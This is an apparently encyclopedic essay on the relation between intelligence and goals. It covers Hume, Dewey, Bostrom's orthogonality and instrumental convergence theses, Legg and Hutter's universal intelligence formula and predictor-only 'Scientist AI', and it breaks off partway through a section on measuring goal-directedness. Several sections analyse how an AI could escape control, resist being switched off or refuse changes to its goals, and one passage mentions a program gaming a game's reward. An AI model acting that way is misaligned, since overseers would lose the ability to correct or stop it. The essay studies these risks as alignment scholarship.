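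An assumption that observers need may still be false of some agents. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses badly as a real possibility. If we could rule out such mice in advance, we would not have to assume that we weren't watching one. Dennett and Korsgaard might both deny that a creature could have goals if it never acted to suit them. They would have to defend this by explaining what it is to have a goal or a will, since nothing the mouse did could show whether they were right.

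## Whether intelligence applies to means only or also to goals

We often expect intelligent people to choose good goals as well as effective means. For example, we may understand that a man smokes because he wants to, and still think he would want something else if he were wiser. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasoning can determine goals as well as means. The dispute now matters to people who worry about AI, because some fear that a machine could be far more intelligent than we are and still pursue a worthless or deadly goal.

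### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reasoning can guide our actions but cannot motivate them by itself. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts. If he did not care about paying, knowing the total would not move him to act. Reasoning shows us what causes what, and this affects our actions only if we already care about the cause or the effect. Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a desire either, because only a contrary impulse could hold a desire back, and reason supplies no impulses.

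Hume allowed that we can call a desire unreasonable in two cases, both of which involve a false belief. The desire may depend on something that does not exist, or we may choose means that will not achieve our end. Someone who longs for a fruit because it looks delicious will stop longing for it on learning that it tastes bad. Without such a mistake, Hume held, no desire is contrary to reason. His best-known example is someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched.

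Hume's claim that reason alone cannot give us goals seems wrong to many people. He thought this was because some desires, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for conclusions of reason. When a man gives up smoking because it is bad for him, Hume would say that a calm desire to live has overcome a more intense craving. Kant and Korsgaard give reason a larger role, since they think it requires us to take the means to our ends whether or not we feel like it.

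Aristotle writes that we deliberate about what leads to our ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. This seems to agree with Hume, but in the 1970s the philosopher David Wiggins pointed out that Aristotle's phrase, literally "the things towards the end", can cover what an end consists in as well as what brings it about. A doctor who does not question whether to heal may still have to think hard about what health would be for a 90-year-old patient.

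### Finding out what a good holiday is

Suppose a woman wants a good holiday. She cannot yet look for the means, because she doesn't know what would count as a good holiday. She first considers a week on a beach, but when she imagines it in detail she realises she would be bored by the third day. A walking tour appeals to her more, but she would have to book a different guesthouse every night, and she notices how much she dreads organising anything. When her brother offers her his spare room near some hills, she accepts at once. She now thinks that a good holiday is a few days' walking in company with nothing to plan, although a week ago she would not have called a stay with her brother a holiday.

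Wiggins thought that much of our deliberation is like this. The woman's main difficulty is finding a description of a good holiday that she can accept and act on. Henry Richardson developed the idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), arguing that people can make a vague end specific in better or worse ways, depending on how well the result fits their other ends. Aurel Kolnai had argued in the 1960s that we deliberate about ends even when we seem to be choosing means, because each means affects other things we care about. The beach might be the cheapest way for the woman to get some sun, but going there would use up the only week in which she could see her brother.

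John Dewey defended a more radical view in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He called the goal that guides an action an "end-in-view", and held that we form and revise such goals as we work out how to reach them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would reach across is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. By the time she knows how she could get to the lake, she no longer wants to go. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what reaching it would require and what it would lead to.

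Hume could reply that the walker was afraid of injury all along, and reasoning only showed her that the lake would put her in danger. Dewey agreed that all deliberation takes some likes and dislikes for granted. But he denied that we add them up using weights we already have. A man who usually cares more about price than style may need a suit to interview for a job that would pay much more than his present one. He has to decide how much style matters this time. His old priorities do not settle it, especially as his tastes may change if he gets the job.

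A follower of Hume could say that the man already had the right weights and merely discovered them. This may be true of some choices, but it is hard to believe of all. Dennett's customer, who orders baked beans and is then asked how many, has to invent a preference. The woman may likewise have had no ranking of beaches and spare rooms until she thought about them.

A better objection to Dewey is that he confuses an end with the plan for achieving it. The walker might still want to be at the lake and have given up only on trying to get there. The objection seems right about the lake, but it does not apply to the holiday, because the woman had no definite end to begin with.

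So thinking can change what people aim at, and doing this well is plausibly part of being intelligent. But in each of these examples, the new goal depends on other things the person cares about. Dewey gives no reason to expect that people who care about very different things would end up with the same goals if they thought harder. And a creature with only one, perfectly definite goal would have nothing to make more specific and no other goal to weigh against it.

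### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

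Bostrom's "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis does not depend on Hume's view of desire. Even if some beliefs can motivate us by themselves, an intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. The thesis also does not imply that all goals are equally rational. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, for instance by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

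Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes agents that want to be less intelligent and goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complicated and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For agents that people could actually build, he claims only that high intelligence constrains their goals very little.

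He begins with AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that would maximise whatever reward we gave it. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so no one can build it. But suppose something like it tried to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks no efficient machine could have that goal must believe that even this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail given a million years, vast resources and a strong incentive to succeed.

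Armstrong's best argument about systems far more intelligent than people uses an "oracle", a machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen. Engineers could connect it to an AI of human-level intelligence whose goal was to make paperclips. This AI would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, and choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together, the two would be a superintelligent system with the same goal. So if no such system is possible, it seems no oracle is possible either.

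The argument works only if the oracle answers questions regardless of what the questioner plans to do with the answers. An oracle that cared about people might refuse to explain how to turn them into paperclips, or might lie. Someone who thinks great intelligence brings concern for others could therefore accept that machines might know all the answers, but deny that we could use those machines for any goal we liked. Armstrong would reply that predicting consequences is a general skill, and that it would be strange if a system could have it only while pursuing certain goals.

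In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky also defends a stronger version, in which an odd goal need not make an agent any less efficient. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problem and could solve it just as well. It would not have to overlook how pointless paperclips are.

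### Two meanings of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis is part of a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, state the argument like this:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

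"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (Müller and Cannon, 2021) examines an argument for existential risk that has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI could escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The paper holds that both are true only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do so too, which casts doubt on the second premise if it refers to general intelligence. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be unbeatable at chess but know nothing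 beyond the board, so it is unclear how it could escape anyone's control.

Müller and Cannon argue that a chess machine would need general intelligence, not just skill at chess, to realise that it could win more often if it had more computers and no one could switch it off, because it would have to step back from the game and reconsider what is relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine playing Go could step back far enough to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, it could presumably also question whether winning at Go matters.

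Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligent Go player could ask whether killing everyone would be bad, but that asking might not change anything. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go player could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, for example, but would be too intelligent to believe it. As for killing everyone, if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the player will conclude that it is not bad in itself. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the player may agree that it is bad and still not care.

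This is a good reply, and the example of the general supports it. She gives up the battle to win the war, so she is revising one goal to serve another. The Go player can likewise rob a bank to help it win its game. It could give up winning only if it had a further goal that winning did not serve.

Dung similarly argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligent machine might write better papers on moral philosophy than any human and still have no wish to do what the papers recommend. If its goal were to make paperclips, it could reconsider that goal, but changing it would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine would have no motive to change it.

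Müller and Cannon could point out that people do revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is not very convincing, since people on hunger strike refuse food for a cause. It seems more plausible that people revise their goals because they have many, mostly vague goals that often conflict. The replies to Müller and Cannon are therefore strongest for a machine with one definite goal. A machine with many vague goals might have to revise them much as Dewey described, though its revised goals would still depend on its original ones.

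Häggström admits that his reasoning would fail if three controversial claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted the first claim or leaned towards it.

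About 41% of them also accepted or leaned towards internalism, which in its strong form is the view that no one can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung argues that internalism offers no protection, even though it sounds like Häggström's third claim. Internalists know that a professor of ethics could feel no pull towards acting well, but they say that such a person is not making sincere moral judgements. They could say the same about a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone. We would be safe only if moral knowledge changed what the machine did, and a theory about what counts as a sincere judgement does not show that it would.

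Müller and Cannon are right that the argument needs to use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. But the ability to predict and plan across many subjects might be enough to make a machine uncontrollable, and they don't show that a machine with this ability would also have better goals.

### Intelligence that develops with goals

Intelligence might be unable to develop under some goals, even if it could serve any goal once developed. In living things, intelligence and goals seem to develop together. According to Dewey, a newborn baby first cries without any goal. It finds that crying brings milk, and only then begins to cry in order to be fed, so it acquires a goal and a means at the same time.

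*The Value Alignment Problem* (Bruiger, 2021) argues that intelligence is never independent of goals in organisms, including people. Their senses and skills are adapted to particular surroundings, and things matter to them because they have a stake in surviving. Bruiger holds that any truly autonomous agent maintains itself as an organism does, and that its only ultimate goal is to keep existing. On this view, the idea of an intelligence that could serve any goal is an abstraction from people's limited freedom.

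But an ability can later serve goals other than the ones that shaped it. We play the piano with hands that evolved long before pianos existed. People have used their evolved intelligence to plan their own deaths, or to live as celibate monks. Bruiger accepts that we sometimes pursue goals contrary to our survival, but stresses that our bodies still motivate most of what we do. That is true, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that other goals be possible.

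Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, it may be hard to train a very capable system without giving it some moral sense. But Dung would say that such a moral sense need not include any desire to act well.

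Dung argues that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities without particular goals. Current training methods give some evidence that abilities do not depend on goals in this way. In reinforcement learning, engineers can reward a program for almost anything, and it will often become very good at getting the reward. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles instead of playing it properly. However, rewards that come too rarely do not work, and no one knows whether a system could learn a very wide range of abilities under every kind of reward.

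Curiosity may be a goal that learning requires. Yudkowsky replies that a paperclip maker could do science without being curious, because it would see that science leads to more paperclips. That is plausible once the paperclip maker understands what science is for. But a system that has only begun to learn, like a newborn baby, cannot yet see how its discoveries will be useful, so it may need to enjoy exploring for its own sake. Its designers might still be able to change its goals after it had learned enough. How systems learn may therefore rule out some ways of producing an intelligent paperclip maker without making one impossible.

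### When different goals call for the same means

Agents with very different final goals may still do similar things. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate more digits of pi both need energy and materials, and neither will achieve much if someone switches it off. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

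How useful each of these is depends on the agent's situation. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. But even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then gather more resources to check that it had counted correctly, as long as the extra checks did not use up anything it cared about.

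A small example shows why many goals might favour the same first step. An agent is in a room with two exits. The first leads only to A, and the second leads to a choice between B and C. Suppose we do not know the agent's goal, so we draw the rewards for A, B and C independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the three is then equally likely to be the best, and ties have no chance of occurring. The agent should take the second exit unless A is the best, so

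P(second exit is best) = P(max(B, C) > A) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

If the second exit leads to n outcomes instead of two, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 90% when there are nine. Suppose A is being switched off and the other outcomes are what the agent could do if it kept running. Then, for most goals drawn this way, the agent does better by staying on.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), using symmetries in an agent's environment. In the small example, we can take any set of rewards that makes A best and swap A's reward with B's or C's. This gives two sets of rewards that favour the second exit for every one that favours the first.

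The result depends heavily on how we draw the rewards and when they arrive. In the following cases, each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 unless the table gives another range:

| Change to the example | How often the second exit is best |
|---|---|
| No change | 2/3 |
| B and C always have the same reward as each other | 1/2 |
| A's reward is between 0 and 2 | 1/3 |
| B and C take one step longer to reach, which halves their value | 1/3 |

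A calculation like this does not give the probability that a real AI system would resist being switched off, because engineers do not choose goals at random. It also describes the best policy for each goal, whereas a trained system may follow a much worse one. And an agent can keep its options open without harming anyone.

Bruiger objects that having a goal does not make a machine protect itself. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would not have tried to stay switched on unless someone had told it to. This is true of Deep Blue, which had no information about its switch. But a machine needs no such instruction if it chooses actions by predicting how they will affect its goal, and can predict that being switched off would make it fail. It may still have other reasons to let itself be switched off. Instrumental convergence therefore depends on what a system can predict,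 as well as on its having a goal.

### Possible, permanent or beyond criticism

Keeping one's final goals is on Bostrom's list because an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it. A paperclip maker would refuse to become kinder for a similar reason. This makes it easy to confuse three claims about a goal:

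- An agent could have it at any level of intelligence.
- An agent that had it would keep it while becoming more intelligent.
- No one could rationally criticise the agent for having it.

The orthogonality thesis is a version of the first claim, and it could be true even if goals often changed. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker. It offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip maker refuses. The paperclip maker agrees because that will result in more paperclips. In Bostrom's less dramatic examples, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, and people decide to have children knowing that they will come to care about them in a way they don't yet.

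In all these cases the agent chooses the change, but goals might also drift without anyone choosing it. Häggström reports Armstrong's suggestion that an AI's goals might settle at one of a limited number of points as the AI revises them, just as a marble rolling over uneven ground comes to rest in one of several hollows, depending on where it starts. If so, an AI could have almost any goal for a while, but only a few would last.

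Whether a goal is open to criticism is a separate question from whether an agent will keep it. If Parfit is right, the man in his example has an irrational preference, but he might be highly intelligent and keep it all his life. Even if Hume is right that no desire is in itself contrary to reason, people can lose their desires through illness or change them because of advertising. We can call it absurd to want nothing but paperclips without supposing that our criticism would make the paperclip maker stop.

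The first claim also doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly objects that people defend the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have bad goals, then write as though they had shown something stronger, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. How likely an AI is to have bad goals depends on how people build and train it. As Yudkowsky points out, orthogonality also implies that it is possible to build a kind AI.

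## Whether intelligence is the ability to achieve goals

People who disagree about whether a superintelligent machine could have no goal except making paperclips may mean different things by intelligence. A popular definition among AI researchers is the ability to achieve goals. If this definition is right, a system is intelligent only if its actions tend to suit its goals, much as James thought that something has a mind only if it chooses means to ends.

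### Seventy definitions and one more

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Legg and Hutter gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and computer scientists. They noticed that the definitions commonly treat intelligence as a property of an agent that interacts with an environment, and relate it to success at some goal and to how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

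Some definitions of intelligence are very close to "the ability to achieve goals". The psychologist Robert Sternberg calls intelligence your skill in achieving whatever you want in life, which might be good grades for one person and success at basketball for another. Other definitions don't mention goals. One dictionary defines intelligence as the capacity to learn, reason and understand, and the psychologist R. W. Young defined it as the faculty by which we see order in what had seemed disordered.

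Legg and Hutter reply that their definition implicitly includes learning and understanding, because an agent needs both to succeed in many environments. But understanding could help us achieve goals without being the same as achieving them, just as strong legs help us win races.

They have a better argument against definitions that list particular abilities. If intelligence meant having knowledge, a library might be intelligent. If it meant abstract thought or imagination, we would still have to say what those are. But we can observe how well a dog, a person or a machine achieves goals without first deciding which mental abilities it should use.

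### The formula

Legg and Hutter made their definition exact in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Some agents can't be told a goal in words, so they used rewards, as animal trainers do. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, and it has to learn what earns rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it is best to guess one every time, but an intelligent player would notice if they were biased and change strategy.

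The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **μ** is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The sum covers every environment that has computable probabilities and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it is always between 0 and 1.
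- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program in bits.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also equals 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the evidence, but most of us would call 10 the intelligent one.

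Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Expected reward in each environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525 |

The generalist narrowly comes first, although it is never the best at anything. Deep Blue is more like the specialist in the second row. It was superb at chess, but because chess is only one fairly complex environment, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward.

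The formula also favours agents that look ahead. In an environment that Legg and Hutter compare to a playground slide, an agent earns a small reward for each step it rests at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down earns a larger reward. Over the first two steps, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0 + 1/4, or 0.25. A program that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom.

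### Which language to measure complexity in

An environment's complexity depends on the programming language we use to describe it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If another language needed one more bit for the third environment, its weight would fall from 1/8 to 1/16. The generalist would then score 0.6 × 0.8125 = 0.4875, and the specialist in the simplest environment would rank first. Legg and Hutter accept that rankings can change this way. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple, but they know of no elegant way to choose the right language.

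In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved a more damaging result. For any program that chooses its actions without randomness, however foolish it seems, there is a reference machine that gives it very nearly the highest possible score. This is because the machine's language has its shortest descriptions for environments that punish any departure from what the program does. The formula therefore ranks agents only once someone has chosen a language, and it includes no criterion for choosing a sensible one.

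No one can calculate the score exactly either, since no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original formula as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition need not also serve as a test. Mathematicians have a precise definition of a random sequence, although they can check a sequence for only some of the possible patterns. Similarly, researchers could estimate an agent's intelligence by testing it in a sample of environments.

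### Achieving goals without intelligence

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C, but no one would call it intelligent. Using means that suit a single goal is therefore not enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter can agree, since they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a thermostat can only regulate temperature.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that adapting to many environments is not enough for intelligence either. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, some viruses infect several species, and birds migrate partly by instinct. The tardigrade is a strong example because it survives the cold through its body's structure rather than by choice. Chen's example of jumping spiders, which stalk different prey in different ways, is weaker because that might well take a little intelligence.

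Migration is a better example, since flying south for the winter is an excellent means of finding food. In the 1950s, the biologist A. C. Perdeck caught starlings migrating through the Netherlands and released them in Switzerland. The adults turned towards their usual winter home, but the young birds kept flying in the same direction as before, and many ended up in Spain and southern France. The young birds' behaviour suited their goal only as long as no one moved them. Legg and Hutter deal with cases like this fairly well by requiring an agent to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

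The formula also deals with most kinds of luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note whenever you say yes. You don't know that he will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter think that yes is the more intelligent answer, given what you know. In most simple environments, people who notice patterns do better than people who don't, so they will usually score higher on the formula. But the reason for saying yes is that you have grounds to believe it will work, whereas the formula counts only what actually happens.

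A lookup table is harder to exclude. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass for a person in conversation by finding each reply in an enormous list. Richens and colleagues' theorem allows a similar agent, which only follows a table of actions. With four possible observations at each step, its table would need more than 10⁶⁰ entries to cover every series of 100 observations. No one could build it, but it could in principle do extremely well. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence score. A table that copied enough of AIXI's choices could come as close to that score as we like, because rewards in the distant future and in very complex environments add almost nothing to the total.

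Legg and Hutter accept this result and say they "simply do not care" how an agent works if it can solve a huge range of problems. This is reasonable if we want to know what a machine could do for us. But we often use intelligence to explain why someone does well. The table does well because whoever filled it in had already worked out what to do in every situation, so the intelligence seems to have been theirs. Legg and Hutter mention a proposal by David Dowe that would exclude such tables from the Turing test by requiring a machine to have a compressed representation of what it is talking about.

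### How quickly an agent learns

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) excludes the table in a different way, by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Chen compares this to the way we call children gifted because they learn fast, not because they know a lot. Suppose two programs are equally good at winning chess games, but one needed a hundred practice games to get that good and the other needed a million. By Chollet's standard, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal. The table never acquires any skills, so by this standard it isn't intelligent at all.

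Legg and Hutter's formula partly accounts for this, since slow learners miss rewards while they are learning. But an agent that happened to know everything from the start would score even higher. Legg and Hutter also object to including efficiency in the definition, arguing that a rat that could think as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain. This seems right about brains and computing power, but Chollet is mainly interested in how much experience a system needs.

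Chollet's definition still involves goals, because learning to play chess well means learning to win. The definition gives a reason to deny that achieving goals is sufficient for intelligence, but not to deny that it is necessary.

### Forming the problem

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's agent has a goal before it does anything. Having a goal means having a problem to solve, and they think intelligence starts earlier, with forming the problem. Babies learn to talk although nothing they say is clear at first. Two agents that meet without knowing each other's goals may form new goals as they interact. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore describe intelligence as a process in which agents and their goals gradually take shape.

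They also argue that a "universal goal" would be absurd, because anything an agent did to achieve one part of it would work against another. This is true, but Legg and Hutter give an agent one goal in each environment, rather than every goal at once. The agent has to learn from its rewards what that goal is, so it partly identifies the problem itself.

Unlike the woman planning her holiday, the agent never has to decide what should count as a reward. If deciding this well takes intelligence, Weinbaum and Veitas have found something that the definition leaves out. The woman was still guided by other things she cared about, though. People can be intelligent while their goals are vague, but it doesn't follow that something could be intelligent with no goals at all.

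### Systems that only predict

A system that only made accurate predictions would be a better example of intelligence without goals. Gamez (2025), in *P*, suggests that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. Gamez's measure adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to account for how complex the predictions and the environment are. Gamez tried it on an agent in a virtual maze and on one that predicted series of data. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, also test AI models on prediction, along with the ability to compress information.

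One advantage of measuring prediction is that we don't have to compare rewards. Chen points out that a program may play a puzzle game only for points, whereas a person may give up some points to have more fun. The person's lower score would then partly reflect what they wanted, not how well they could think. Chen still considers prediction alone too narrow, and defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This definition again depends on goals, at least if a system benefits only from what serves its goals.

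Legg and Hutter regard tests of prediction as limited versions of their own test. An example is José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because every second letter follows the pattern a, c, e, g, while the others move backward through the alphabet. They object that succeeding in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". No doubt it does, but an insightful spectator still seems intelligent.

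Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building a spectator of this kind, which they call Scientist AI. One part would come up with theories to explain data, and the other would use them to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. They think it would be safer than an AI agent because it would have no goals that could conflict with ours.

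Bengio and colleagues treat intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to affect the world as separate properties. A completely paralysed person may be very intelligent but unable to act. Likewise, they think a system could be intelligent without preferring one outcome to another. They argue that an ordinary classifier has no goal but would have a preference if its designers gave one answer twice as much weight as another.

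Weather forecasting can show the difference. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like today. A forecaster that gives rain a probability of q scores log q if it rains and log(1 − q) if it does not. Its average score is

0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 0.7, the true frequency. If the designers double the score for rainy days, the average becomes 1.4 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. The second forecaster does best by exaggerating the chance of rain, like someone who dreads getting wet. The first does best by reporting what usually happens.

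### Whether accuracy is itself a goal

A defender of Legg and Hutter could reply that even the first forecaster has a goal, which is to predict accurately. Its training may have rewarded accuracy, and its forecasts are what something with that goal would produce. On this view, a predictor that does well in many environments is intelligent because it achieves its goal in all of them.

But if being good at something is enough to make it your goal, then intelligent systems achieve goals by definition. We could attribute a goal to any skilled system, just as we can write down a utility function for a robot that only twitches. The claim that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals would then mean little more than that intelligent systems are good at something.

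The question is less trivial for a machine that actually has accuracy as its goal, because it would have a reason to make the world easier to predict. To make its election forecasts right, for example, it might publish forecasts that changed how people voted. Chen describes a similar problem for the theory that brains work to minimise surprise, which seems to imply that we should all find a dark room where nothing happens and stay there.

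Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent this. They want to train their machine in a way that doesn't depend on how its predictions affect the world, and to have it answer questions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. If this worked, the machine would be accurate but would do nothing to make its predictions come true, which is a good reason to deny that accuracy is its goal.

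They admit that a real network would only approximate the ideal and that goals might emerge in unexpected ways, so we don't know whether anyone can build such a machine. But if someone did, and it explained diseases that no doctor had understood, it would be strange to refuse to call it intelligent until we knew whether it had goals.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) includes motivation in its definition of intelligence, so a predictor with no motivation at all would not qualify as intelligent. Ma and Narayanan argue that a pure predictor learns which symbols go together but does not rank any outcome as better than another. This supports Bengio and colleagues' claim that a predictor can lack goals, but it counts against the predictor's intelligence only if intelligence requires motivation.

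They also argue that a system can't understand causes without acting and seeing what happens, so one that only watches might be unable to become very intelligent. By watching alone, you might learn that rain tends to follow a falling barometer, but not whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. However, a predictor could learn from records of other people's experiments. Bengio and colleagues think scientists could also use its predictions to design new experiments, so the predictor could learn about causes without pursuing any goals itself.

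### Having goals and serving them

Ma and Narayanan don't require an intelligent system to come up with its own goals. They say an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent, and they treat the ability to create new goals as a feature of *human* intelligence. In their main example, a person tells a language model to make a certain amount of money, and the model works out which online jobs and products would pay best.

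The ability to achieve goals could mean the ability to achieve your own goals or the ability to serve any goal that someone gives you. Legg and Hutter want to measure something like the second, since their agent's rewards can come from almost anything. But their formula measures intelligence only if the agent wants rewards. They call an agent that acts at random the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". An agent that tried to avoid rewards might score even lower, although avoiding every reward could take as much intelligence as collecting every one. A paralysed person would also score badly, as would someone who was too bored by the tests to try.

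We could fix this by asking how well a system would do if it wanted the rewards and could act. A good predictor might then do very well, because we could use it to choose actions, as Armstrong's paperclip maker uses its oracle. Bengio and colleagues worry that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do, carrying out the answers and telling it what happened. They say the same of a language model that has only learned to predict human text. It has no goals, but another program can use it to pursue one.

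Legg and Hutter themselves allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective. They set this possibility aside because the agent's intelligence would be unobservable and would make no practical difference. That may be true of an agent that never does anything, but a predictor with no goals would show its intelligence whenever we asked it a question, and its answers could make a great deal of practical difference because we could use them to pursue our own goals.

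## Whether more capable AI systems pursue their goals more consistently

A system that only answers questions need not pursue any goal, but companies now train most leading language models to carry out tasks as well. People often assume that such systems will pursue their goals more consistently as they become more capable. "Consistently" could mean that a system makes full use of its abilities, gets the same result every time, has preferences that fit together, or keeps to its goal when something gets in the way. Researchers have measured each of these, and the results differ.

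### How much of their ability models use

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or it may not be making full use of its abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that consistent failure may show only a lack of ability, and measures such as MEG make no allowance for this. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what models achieve with what they could achieve if they fully used the abilities that a task requires:

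goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-use performance − random performance)

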